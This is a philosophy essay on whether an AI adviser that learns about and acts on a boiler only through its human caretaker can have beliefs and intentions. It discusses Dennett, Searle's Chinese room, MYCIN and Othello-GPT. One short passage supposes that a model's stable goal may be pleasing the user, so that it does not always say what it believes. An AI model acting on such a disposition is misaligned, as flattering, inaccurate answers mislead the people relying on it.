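# Can an AI system that sees and acts only through people have beliefs and intentions about the world?

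## Systems that see and act only through people

Some AI systems learn about the physical world only from what people tell them, and change it only by getting people to do things. Whether such a system can have beliefs and intentions about that world is a question in the philosophy of mind. The question already applies to a medical program from the 1970s, but a more everyday example shows its parts more clearly.

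Mara is the caretaker of a block of flats with an old boiler in the cellar. The boiler has a temperature gauge, a few hand valves and no electronics. Mara has an AI adviser on her phone that takes in and puts out text. One evening she types "gauge says 88, was 75 this morning". The adviser answers "open valve B two turns". Valve B sends more hot water out to the radiators, which cools the boiler. Mara may or may not then open the valve.

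### From the boiler to the adviser and back

The temperature of the water in the boiler doesn't depend on what anyone types about it. Mara is the *reporter*, the person who tells the system about the situation. She reads the needle, rounds the figure, decides to mention the temperature but not the puddle under the pump, and types. The adviser receives only a short string of characters. Whatever inside the adviser leads from that string to an answer can be called its "internal states", a neutral term, since whether any of these states are beliefs or intentions is the point in dispute. The adviser then produces a message, which can't cool the water by itself. Mara now becomes the *executor*, the person who carries out what the system requests. If she turns the valve, hot water flows out and the needle falls to 79, but the adviser has no information about this until she types again.

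Suppose Mara's next message is "still 88". She may not have touched the valve, or she may have turned the wrong one. She may also have turned the right one to no effect, or the needle may be stuck. Her message would be the same in each case. The adviser can ask her which it was, but the answer would also come from her.

Unlike Mara's adviser, which has a great deal inside it but senses and acts only through people, a thermostat has almost nothing inside it but senses the room's temperature and controls the boiler directly. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a believer is any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent, and he is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough.

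The person who reports to the system and the person who acts for it can be different people. In a hospital, a laboratory technician may supply a test result and a nurse may give the injection, and neither needs to know what the other did.

### Belief, intention and content

Philosophers call a mental state *intentional* when it is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind aimed like a drawn bow at its object, and warns against confusing it with the ordinary word "intention". A fear that the boiler will burst is intentional, even though nobody intends it to burst. The *content* of an intentional state is what it is about and how it represents that thing. Mara's belief that the boiler is too hot is about the boiler and represents it as too hot. Her fear that the boiler is too hot would have the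 same content.

People commonly have beliefs about things they have never seen. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman named Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, and she can believe this without having seen him in person. This is still puzzling, because Ava's belief is a state inside her, yet it is the belief it is partly because of a relation to a man who may be far away in space or time. The adviser differs from Ava in that it has never been near a boiler of any kind, while she has presumably met other people. Much of the argument about such systems concerns how much this difference matters.

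If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas an intention is carried out by changing the world to match it. Mara keeps a log of how she finds the valves, and her employer gives her a sheet of jobs to do. Both might contain the line "valve B, two turns open". If the valve turns out to be shut, the log is wrong and she should correct it, but the job sheet isn't wrong, and she should open the valve. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 by comparing a customer's shopping list with a detective's list of what the customer puts in the bag. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle later generalised the point, saying that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, while desires and intentions have a world-to-mind one. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) rejects direction of fit as an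 account of what separates the two kinds of state, so it is safer to use the idea to illustrate the difference than to define it.

Desires have the same direction of fit as intentions, so something else must distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the philosopher Michael Bratman's answer, which is commitment. An intention controls conduct, is not readily reconsidered, and feeds into further reasoning about means. Someone who merely wants the boiler cooler may do nothing about it, whereas someone who intends to cool it has settled on bringing that about. If valve B jams, she looks for another way, and she doesn't meanwhile adopt a plan that would heat the boiler. This report uses "intention" to mean this state of having settled on bringing something about. Like most philosophers of action, it treats intention as a mental state. A minority, following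 Anscombe, hold that to intend something is already to be under way with doing it. Their view puts more weight on the doing, which the adviser leaves to Mara.

The wording of the adviser's message is only weak evidence that the adviser has an intention. "Open valve B two turns" has the form of an order, and an order, like an intention, is carried out by changing the world. But a notice on the cellar wall reading "if overheating, open valve B" has the same form, and nobody thinks the notice has an intention.

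### Conduits and interpreters

How much Mara matters depends on what she does with the signals that go through her. A *conduit* passes them on without understanding or judging them. Imagine a stand-in for Mara who can't read the adviser's language. He copies the shapes on the dial into the phone, and he has a card that pairs each possible reply with a movement of the hand. A cable and a motor could do his job. (Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages from a rulebook without understanding them, puts such a person inside the system instead of at its edge.)

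Mara is an interpreter rather than a conduit. A conduit can add errors to the loop, but Mara also applies her own judgement to what she reports and what she does. She knows that the gauge sticks in cold weather, so she types "says 88 but I doubt it". When she reads the instruction about valve B, she remembers that the plumber has taken a radiator off the wall in flat 3, where an open valve would cause a flood. She may refuse, or she may give the valve one turn instead of two and forget to mention it. On almost any theory, Mara also has beliefs and intentions about the boiler. If the boiler ends up cooler, it is an open question who cooled it, and that question looks quite different in the case of the stand-in and his card.

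Most people in such loops act partly as conduits and partly on their own judgment. A nurse who copies a number from a laboratory slip is close to a conduit for that number, but the same nurse may refuse to give a dose that looks wrong.

### MYCIN, an early case

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It had no contact with patients. A doctor at a terminal answered its questions about the patient's age and sex, the suspected site of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and MYCIN then recommended a course of antibiotics.

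MYCIN had a doctor type in the data partly for engineering convenience. According to the makers' history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team first had in mind a program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions by drawing on three separate Stanford computers, for the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and bacteriology. Linking the three was difficult, and having a physician enter the data avoided the problem, at least in the short term. The medical rules also came through people, since specialists stated them and programmers put them into the machine.

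MYCIN's internal states are far easier to inspect than those of a modern language model. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that the program stored each fact as an attribute, an object and a value. For example, the attribute could be the Gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups), the object a particular organism, and the value "gram-positive". The 1975 version had 65 such attributes and 200 rules. Under one rule, roughly, if an organism's identity was uncertain and it was gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, the program concluded that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. The program worked backwards from its goal, looking for rules that would yield the conclusion it needed and then for the facts those rules required, until it reached something it had to ask the doctor, such as whether the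 patient was feverish. It stored the doctor's typed answer as a new triple. Whether such a triple amounts to a belief about a bacterium is open to argument, but it is an identifiable item with a specific role in the program's reasoning.

McCarthy notes that the user could type only single words or standard phrases. The doctor still did more than relay data, because many of the questions called for clinical judgement. One standard question was whether there was evidence that the patient had a given infection, and a one-word answer to that can rest on years of training. When MYCIN gave advice, it could also explain its reasoning, so that the physician could decide whether to accept the advice.

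The program had no representation of that physician. McCarthy lists what it could hold information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list leaves out doctors, hospitals, illness and death. In the section of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, he points out that MYCIN acted by advising a doctor, so a program that fully planned its actions would have to work out what the doctor would do with the advice. MYCIN didn't do this, and it didn't predict how the treatment would affect the patient, so it had no predictions that a later report could show to be wrong.

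McCarthy gave the example that MYCIN, if told a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before. McCarthy expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, so the program could do without common sense because the physician had some. When used within its specialty and as its makers intended, MYCIN scored about as well as experts in bacterial disease, though it had not gone into production use when he wrote.

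Mara's adviser is a harder case than MYCIN, especially for intention, because it can at least write sentences about caretakers, including reluctant ones.

### How far the dependence reaches now

MYCIN and the adviser both receive input and produce output, so each has contact with something. The adviser has direct contact with the text Mara types. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes a standard textbook that characterises AI as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions", and by that standard the adviser has percepts (her typing) and actions (its replies). It is a *human-mediated system* only with respect to some part of the world, here the boiler. Its dependence on Mara can also be reduced in steps. A web browser would let it look up the boiler's manual without her, though people wrote the manual. If she sent a photograph of the gauge,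 she would not have to read it, but she would still choose where to point the phone. With a fixed camera in the cellar, she would no longer need to report what is there but would still carry out the adviser's advice. Adding a motor on valve B would remove her from the loop altogether.

Current systems can already see and act directly in many digital settings. List cites the view of the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the most advanced models handle images, audio and video as well as text, and can connect to robotic devices. Agents built on such models run code and browse the web, and according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, they also build websites and transfer money. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*, from February 2026, describes AI models as largely unable to interact with the physical world. RentAHuman,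 a website where agents can pay people for physical errands, appeared the same year, though Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls its success "symbolic for now". Robots and motorised valves exist, so this limitation is common but not inevitable. An adviser restricted to text is by now a simplified case, but an agent that can book the plumber, pay him and read his invoice still depends on him to find out what state the pipe is in.

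### Three questions in one

To ask whether Mara's adviser has beliefs and intentions about the boiler is to ask three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

List would count the adviser as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Searle holds that nothing is genuinely mental unless it is available to consciousness. Someone who agrees with him and thinks the adviser has no consciousness will deny that it has beliefs, whether it relies on Mara or has a sensor on every pipe in the building.

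Mara has a great deal to do with what the adviser's states would be about. Suppose some state in the adviser leads from her typed report of "88" to the advice about valve B. That state might be about the boiler, the report itself, or what people tend to type when they have boilers. People's beliefs can also depend on what they believe about an informant. In one of Dennett's examples, a man comes to believe something false because he believes, truly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is pretty clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. If the adviser works in the same way, its beliefs about the boiler rest on beliefs about Mara.

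**Would they be its own?** A plan of the cellar is about the cellar only because people draw and read plans that way. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*, as opposed to original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone interpreting or using the thing. The adviser's states might be about the boiler only in the derived sense.

The answers can differ. The plan is about something but has no beliefs, and a system might have beliefs fully its own that are all about text. The answers may also differ for belief and intention, because the adviser can have the gauge reading as soon as Mara types it, but the valve turns only if she decides to turn it.

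## What counts as a belief or an intention when all behaviour is talk

A neighbour who thinks Mara's boiler is too hot will say so, keep his hand off the pipes and look puzzled if they turn out to be lukewarm, but Mara's adviser can only say so. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about whether saying so is enough for one. Some look only at what a system does, others at what happens inside it or at whether it is conscious.

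### Belief as the best prediction

Dennett notes that a physicist could predict an alarm clock from the state of its gears and springs, while other people assume that it works as designed and expect it to ring at the hour shown. We can also predict people, animals and some machines by working out what a rational agent in their situation, with their purpose, ought to believe and want, and expecting them to act accordingly. Dennett calls this method the *intentional stance* and bases his account of believers on it. On this view, known as *interpretationism*, a system's beliefs are the ones that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

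Dennett credits a system with believing the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The adviser's only experience of this boiler is what Mara has typed, so we credit it with believing that the gauge has gone from 75 to 88, but with no opinion about the puddle under the pump, which she never mentioned. If we also credit it with wanting the boiler to be safe, we can predict that it will tell her to turn off the burner if she types "96 now and the pipes are banging". That prediction will probably come true, and nobody could reach it by working through the network's arithmetic by hand.

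One can also treat a lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and predict correctly that it won't move. Dennett rejects this case because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so the beliefs add nothing to the prediction. Attributing beliefs to the adviser does add something. List still raises the worry that this makes agency depend largely on who is looking. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles. If they saw only particles, they would miss that a stockbroker could have placed the same order with quite different finger movements and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Likewise, the adviser could tell Mara about the valve in a hundred different wordings, or in Polish if she reads it, and she would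 turn the same handle.

### Thermostats and the unity condition

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. On his account, a thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He chose the example knowing that people can understand a thermostat perfectly well without the concept of belief.

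Searle thought the claim absurd. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science* quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the digital computer. He recalls that when he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy listed the three beliefs. The anecdote doesn't explain why it is wrong to attribute those beliefs to a thermostat.

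Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, does explain it without mentioning consciousness. His *unity condition* allows talk of beliefs and wants only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. This animal fails the condition because a single trigger covers every case. Another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. If its situations share only that it can do something in each to get food, and its movements share only that they bring it food, then it makes sense to say that it wants food and thinks it knows how to get some. To allow for error, Bennett requires only that the situation resemble, to that animal's senses, others in which food really is available. A thermostat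 fails as the first animal does, because it closes its switch whenever the temperature drops below the setting, which leaves nothing for beliefs to unify.

Mara's adviser does much better. Mara might type a gauge reading, or that the pipes are banging, or that a tenant has scalded his hand at the tap. The adviser might direct her to a valve or the burner, ask about the pump, or suggest ringing a plumber. All of her messages point to an overheating boiler, and each of the answers would help if she acted on it. A language model produces all these answers by the same mechanism, calculating which word is likely to come next. But that mechanism also produces wedding speeches and tax advice, and Bennett wants an explanation that covers just the cases in question. The adviser is still a weaker case than the animal, because the animal's movements get it fed, whereas the adviser's answers don't cool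 anything unless Mara acts on them.

Bennett also uses the condition to decide what a creature wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby, or just to climb a tree. If its calls always get the others to behave in some way that suits the presence of a leopard, but don't always send them up trees, the better answer is that it wants them to believe there is a leopard. We can test the adviser in a similar way. Suppose Mara writes that opening valve B would flood flat 3, and the adviser gives her instructions about the burner instead. Following either message would cool the boiler, so opening the valve was only a means to that.

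### Counting speech as action

*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways across a range of actual and possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition uses the other, so a system has both beliefs and desires or neither. Eric Schwitzgebel adds that a full believer is disposed to draw the relevant conclusions and have the relevant conscious experiences, and he counts something with only part of this profile as a borderline case. On his account, an adviser that says the right things about the boiler and draws the right conclusions but feels nothing is a borderline believer.

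In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the source of this account of Schwitzgebel, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take "act" to include verbal behaviour. They discuss *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in English. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its residents receive descriptions of their surroundings and produce descriptions of their actions. The program stores each resident's observations, has the language model rate their importance, and gives the relevant ones back to the model when it plans the resident's next day. One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plans.

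Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect all these conversations if the agent didn't have the goal of holding a party, so interpretationists should accept that it has that goal. They think dispositionalists of Stalnaker's kind should agree, since the agent behaves in ways that would tend to produce a successful party if its beliefs were true. So, in their view, should even those who insist on inner representations, because the stored sentences can be true or false and directly affect what the agent does. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, though not on all of them. The exceptions include theories that define belief by the way human cognition happens to work.

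The argument is persuasive about Smallville but harder to extend to the boiler. Whenever a resident of Smallville produces a sentence saying that it is walking to the café, the simulation moves it there, but Mara may not do what the adviser tells her. On Stalnaker's definition, telling her to open valve B is a way of cooling the boiler only if the adviser believes that she will probably do it. The adviser may well have a state of that kind. MYCIN had no representation of the physician, so it would have difficulty meeting this condition, however good its prescriptions were.

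The stored sentences are also weaker evidence of belief than they look. Dennett warns against thinking of beliefs as sentences in the head. He says that people sometimes come to believe that a particular sentence is true because they use language, but he regards this as a special case and a poor model for belief in general. A file containing the line "the boiler is too hot" doesn't amount to a belief unless the rest of the system treats it as one. This is why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put so much weight on what the program does with its files.

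### Perfect talk from a lookup table

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that the adviser might have no intelligence at all, even if its replies were flawless for as long as anyone tested them. He considers every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always makes a sensible contribution, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It will converse sensibly whatever anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in the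 conversation belongs to the programmers.

Block compares his lookup machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation started. Block also answers the objection that any intelligent machine would owe its intelligence to its makers. He says that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

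If Mara had a lookup adviser instead, its tape would contain a string that begins with "gauge says 88, was 75 this morning" and continues with "open valve B two turns". Its replies would be as sensible as her current adviser's. Anyone who judges by talk alone would have to attribute the same beliefs to both. Bennett's condition doesn't distinguish them either, because their replies fall into the same patterns.

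Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine, because its tape would have to be impossibly long. This matters if the question is whether behaviour is good evidence of belief, because a real system that converses well isn't doing it with a table. Dennett similarly says that his test, though it looks shallow, severely limits how a genuine believer can work inside. The impossibility matters less if the question is what belief *is*, since an imaginary counterexample is enough for that, and Block's seems to be a good one.

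### Looking for the boiler inside the adviser

*Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske would look inside both advisers. They hold that a system believes the boiler is too hot only if it has an inner state that represents the boiler as too hot and has the right influence on what the system does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from such theories. The state should carry information about the world and help cause the system's behaviour. Its effects should follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning, its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and a selection process such as evolution should have produced it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

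One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues built in 2023. They trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained a second program, called a *probe*, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. But the probe might have been working out the board itself, so the researchers changed the model's internal activity to match a different board. The model's predicted moves changed too, which suggests that it was using the representation they had found. The model also did equally well on games from a branch of play left out of its training, which a lookup table couldn't have done.

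Othello-GPT gets all its information about the board from typed reports, as the adviser does about its boiler. But the comparison is limited, because the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas Mara's messages don't determine the temperature of the water. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, and that modelling them may not show much about whether a system grasps physical processes. They also report work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies partly on thousands of one-off rules.

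Two of their other examples are more like the boiler case. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama-2, a model trained on text. In the same year Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and found that the models' activity came to represent the probability of each one. Mara's adviser faces a small version of that problem every evening, because the gauge reading depends on both the water temperature and whether the needle sticks.

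*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system's beliefs as a causal model of the world. It describes a system that answers questions about the weather from written reports and learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows no wind. If its goal is to be right about the weather, a capable system will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from what is usual. A similar case would make a good test of Mara's adviser. She could tell it that the needle is stuck at 88. If it went on giving advice for water at 88 degrees, that would suggest that it represents the reading but not the temperature. If it asked whether the radiators were hot, that would be some evidence that it distinguishes the two.

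### Stable enough to want something?

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. They don't conclude that the models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory also requires dispositions to act. They don't see a model's being able only to write as an obstacle, since much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason why a person who did nothing but type all their life should lack beliefs.

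Instability troubles them more. If the adviser answers "gauge says 88" with "open valve B" but answers "88 on the dial, is that bad?" with "nothing to worry about", it is hard to say what it believes about 88 degrees. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, so an agent playing chess in one conversation would have no interest in a poem from another. Or the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its changing answers would show that it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply lets the adviser keep its desires, but they would no longer be about Mara's boiler.

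Agents that write software give the clearest signs of something like intention. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents break a task into parts, often write out a plan and follow it, and try again when a test fails. But they also point out that the user sets the goal, that current agents keep no memory between sessions, and that training may have given the agents a patchwork of tendencies instead of one coherent set of desires. The objection about goals seems weak, since Mara intends to do the jobs on her job sheet even though her employer writes it. The objection about memory doesn't apply to agents that keep files, as the residents of Smallville do, but it would apply to an adviser that has forgotten valve B by the next evening.

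A related objection comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a genuine belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the model still adapts within a conversation. If Mara writes "sorry, misread it, 68", the model's advice will change even though its parameters don't. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires in the full sense. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, whereas its behaviour provides less evidence than a person's does.

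Goldstein is an author of both papers, and the later one is more cautious. The two are consistent because *AI Wellbeing* deals with agents whose designers gave them files for beliefs and goals, while the later paper deals mainly with language models and chatbots. Mara's adviser could be either kind of system, depending on how its makers built it.

### Thinking without acting, thinking without sensing

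Both papers treat dispositions to act as important to belief. The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines creatures called Weather Watchers that have no such dispositions. They have sensations, thoughts and hopes, and are interested in the local weather, but they can't move or speak and aren't even disposed to try. If such creatures are possible, one can believe that it is about to rain without being disposed to do anything about it, and Stalnaker's definition of belief is wrong. An interpretationist would have no more behaviour to interpret than in the case of the lectern. Schwitzgebel's account fits the case better, because the Weather Watchers have the thoughts and feelings that go with belief.

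If the Weather Watchers can have beliefs without any behaviour at all, then the adviser's lack of hands doesn't prevent it from having them. The example doesn't help show that the adviser can have intentions, because the Weather Watchers can only hope for sun, not decide to bring it about. It also depends on the Weather Watchers being conscious, which is exactly what people doubt about the adviser.

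In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be *pure thinkers*, which can think but can't sense, although what they could think about would be significantly limited. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that they can't think, though he doesn't claim that they do. In the boiler case the limits matter most, because a thinker that could do arithmetic without senses might still be unable to think about heat. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable system could get past these limits by forming hypotheses about whatever produced the text it receives, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

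### Searle's standard

None of this would persuade Searle, who ties original intentionality to consciousness. By his standard, a probe that finds the boiler's temperature in the adviser's activity has found something people can interpret as being about the boiler, just as they can interpret the height of a column of mercury. Goldstein and Levinstein set aside views like his, saying it is difficult to tell whether an AI system could have such basic mental properties, so their results don't count against him.

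Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against tying belief to consciousness. If an advanced alien species contacted us, they say, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. That is plausible, but Searle could reply that we might be confident about the aliens' beliefs because we were taking their consciousness for granted, and might stop ascribing beliefs to them if we learned that they weren't conscious. The example shows that most people ascribe beliefs without first checking for consciousness, but not that beliefs can exist without it.

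### Where Mara makes a difference

Suppose the landlord replaces Mara with a temperature sensor and a motor on valve B. For Searle, this changes nothing. For a representationalist, it matters only if it changes how much information about the boiler the adviser's state carries. A caretaker who made up her readings would give the adviser no information about the water, but a careful one may be better than the sensor, since she can add that she doubts the gauge.

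An interpretationist can credit the adviser with beliefs both before and after the change. But while Mara is there, the best predictions of what it will write next have to take account of what she has told it, what she seems to have understood and whether she is likely to go down to the cellar, so its beliefs are partly about her. On Stalnaker's kind of dispositionalism, the change makes a bigger difference, at least to desire and intention. Sending the command to a motor is a way of cooling the boiler as long as the motor works, but sending it to Mara is a way of cooling the boiler only if she agrees.

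## Whether a person in the causal chain breaks it

The best-known argument that machines understand nothing also relies on a person in the causal chain, but that person, unlike Mara, is inside the machine. The argument began as a criticism of programs that answered questions about restaurants.

### The room and the robot

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that took in short stories and answered questions about things the stories left out. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing the program's job himself, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the characters by their shapes.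 People outside pass in more characters, and he passes back the ones that the rules pick out. Unknown to him, the new characters are questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because he has everything the computer has and still doesn't understand any Chinese.

One common answer, the *robot reply*, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with. The program would control the whole body, so the robot could walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. Supporters say such a robot would have genuine understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains the appeal. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or eaten one, or at least because we have heard people talk about hamburgers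 and could relate what they said to things we knew firsthand. A computer with a body could learn as a child does. Dennett, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad have each endorsed some version of the reply.

Taken literally, the robot reply requires a camera and arms, and Mara's adviser has neither. But Mara's eyes and hands connect it to the boiler, so a supporter of the reply has to decide whether that connection is enough.

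Searle first points out that his opponents, by saying a computer needs a camera and arms to understand, concede that understanding isn't just a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. As before, he receives Chinese symbols and uses rules to choose which ones to hand back. Some of the incoming symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He gets only shapes, whatever the camera is pointing at, and when the robot raises its arm, he has only matched one shape to another. So he doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm. Searle says that the robot doesn't see or intend anything either, and that anyone who found out how it worked would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

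The move from the man to the robot is the weakest part of this argument. The man's ignorance shows that *he* doesn't see the hammer, but we need a further premise to conclude that the robot doesn't. Searle's premise is that we ascribe mental states to the robot only to explain its behaviour, so we have no reason to continue once we know that a man with a rulebook explains it. But a complete account of Mara's neurons would also explain her movements, and we wouldn't then stop crediting her with beliefs. Searle answers that neurons can produce mental states and rulebooks can't, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

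### Fodor's reply and Searle's answer

Jerry Fodor, who had done much to develop the view that thinking is computation, wrote one of the comments published with Searle's article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the same program as a brain isn't enough to give a system the beliefs of the brain's owner. But he thought a computer might have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. He agreed that a connection through a man sitting in the robot's head isn't one of the right ones, but thought Searle was wrong to infer that no other connection would do. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew which connections were the right ones.

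Searle replied that the kind of connection makes no difference. Suppose the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung is causally connected to egg foo yung, by any route. The man in the room can't know this, so the symbol is still only a shape to him. If we told him about the connection, he could interpret the symbol, but then his knowledge of the connection would be giving the symbol its meaning. The robot reply was supposed to explain meaning without assuming that anyone already understood anything.

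This reply assumes that the man, rather than the robot, has to understand. But Fodor was talking about the robot, and we don't normally expect the parts of a thinker to know where their signals come from. No cell in Mara's visual cortex knows that it is connected to an eye. Searle makes a stronger point when he complains that "the right connection" is an empty phrase until somebody says what makes a connection right.

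Fodor later gave a different argument, in an exchange with Searle published in 1991. He held that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, without anyone in between. On that definition the man in the room isn't running the brain's program, so his failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met, because it implied that a man who deliberately carries out the steps of a program isn't carrying them out. Searle seems to be right. Turing had written a chess program for what he called a "paper machine", a list of instructions for a person with a pencil, who needn't know that he is playing chess. It would be odd to deny that this person is running Turing's program.

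Neither version of Fodor's view counts against Mara's adviser. Unlike the man in the robot's head, who does the computer's work, Mara does none of the adviser's. Each step inside the adviser causes the next without her, so the adviser meets even the strict condition of 1991. She stands between the adviser and the boiler, where the robot has a camera and a motor. Fodor came to think that a person in that position doesn't break the causal chain. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he says that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech and asks a botanist is using the botanist as an instrument, much as a chemist uses litmus paper. By the same reasoning, Mara is the adviser's instrument. The adviser's position is somewhat weaker, though, because the person with the tree can choose his botanist and point to the tree he means, while the adviser depends on what Mara decides to mention.

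### Inside, in the line or outside

A person can be part of such a chain in at least three ways. They can do the processing inside the system, act as a conduit between the system and the world, or be outside the system and understand both the boiler and the message. There are human examples of each, some of them imaginary.

The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a case where the intermediary is inside the brain. A thin coating on a Chinese speaker's neurons stops them from firing normally, so a demon who knows only English stimulates each neuron exactly when it would have fired. The demon understands nothing of what the speaker hears, yet the speaker still seems to understand Chinese. Searle agreed that she does, saying that her neurons still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon".

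Searle can say this consistently, because he thinks that neurons can produce understanding and that a computer has no such power for a demon to help with. But it follows that if the robot has no beliefs, that isn't because a person has interrupted the causal chain. Searle would say the same about a robot with a chip in its head. He puts a man there so that we can ask the man what he understands.

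An officer who reads a deciphered message about a ship has a belief about the ship, no matter how many people handled the message without understanding it. The clerk who took it down saw only groups of letters that meant nothing to him, and he passed them on for decoding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote instructions in English during the Second World War for human "computers" who were helping to break German ciphers and didn't need to know what the instructions were for.

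The caretaker's stand-in, who can't read the adviser's messages, is a conduit of this kind, but he is unlikely to stay one for long. The philosopher Tim Crane argues that if Searle had started acting among Chinese people as well as memorising the rules, he would soon have realised what the symbols meant. Searle similarly accepts that if one of his rules told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would quickly guess what the sign meant, although he would then be learning Chinese and no longer just following a program. The man in the robot never gets this chance, because he receives and sends only symbols. The stand-in sees the needle and turns the handle, so after a few evenings he will probably connect one group of shapes with valve B.

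More often, the people in the chain understand what they pass on. A blind woman at a bus stop asks a stranger which bus is coming, and he says it's the 12. He might have misread the number, and he hasn't mentioned that the bus is nearly full, but her new belief that the 12 is coming is still about the bus. A commander who has never seen a certain valley reads in a dispatch that the enemy holds the bridge there, and he orders a colonel to take the hill above it. The scouts may have misjudged what they saw, and the colonel may refuse. We would still say that the commander has beliefs about the bridge and plans for the hill.

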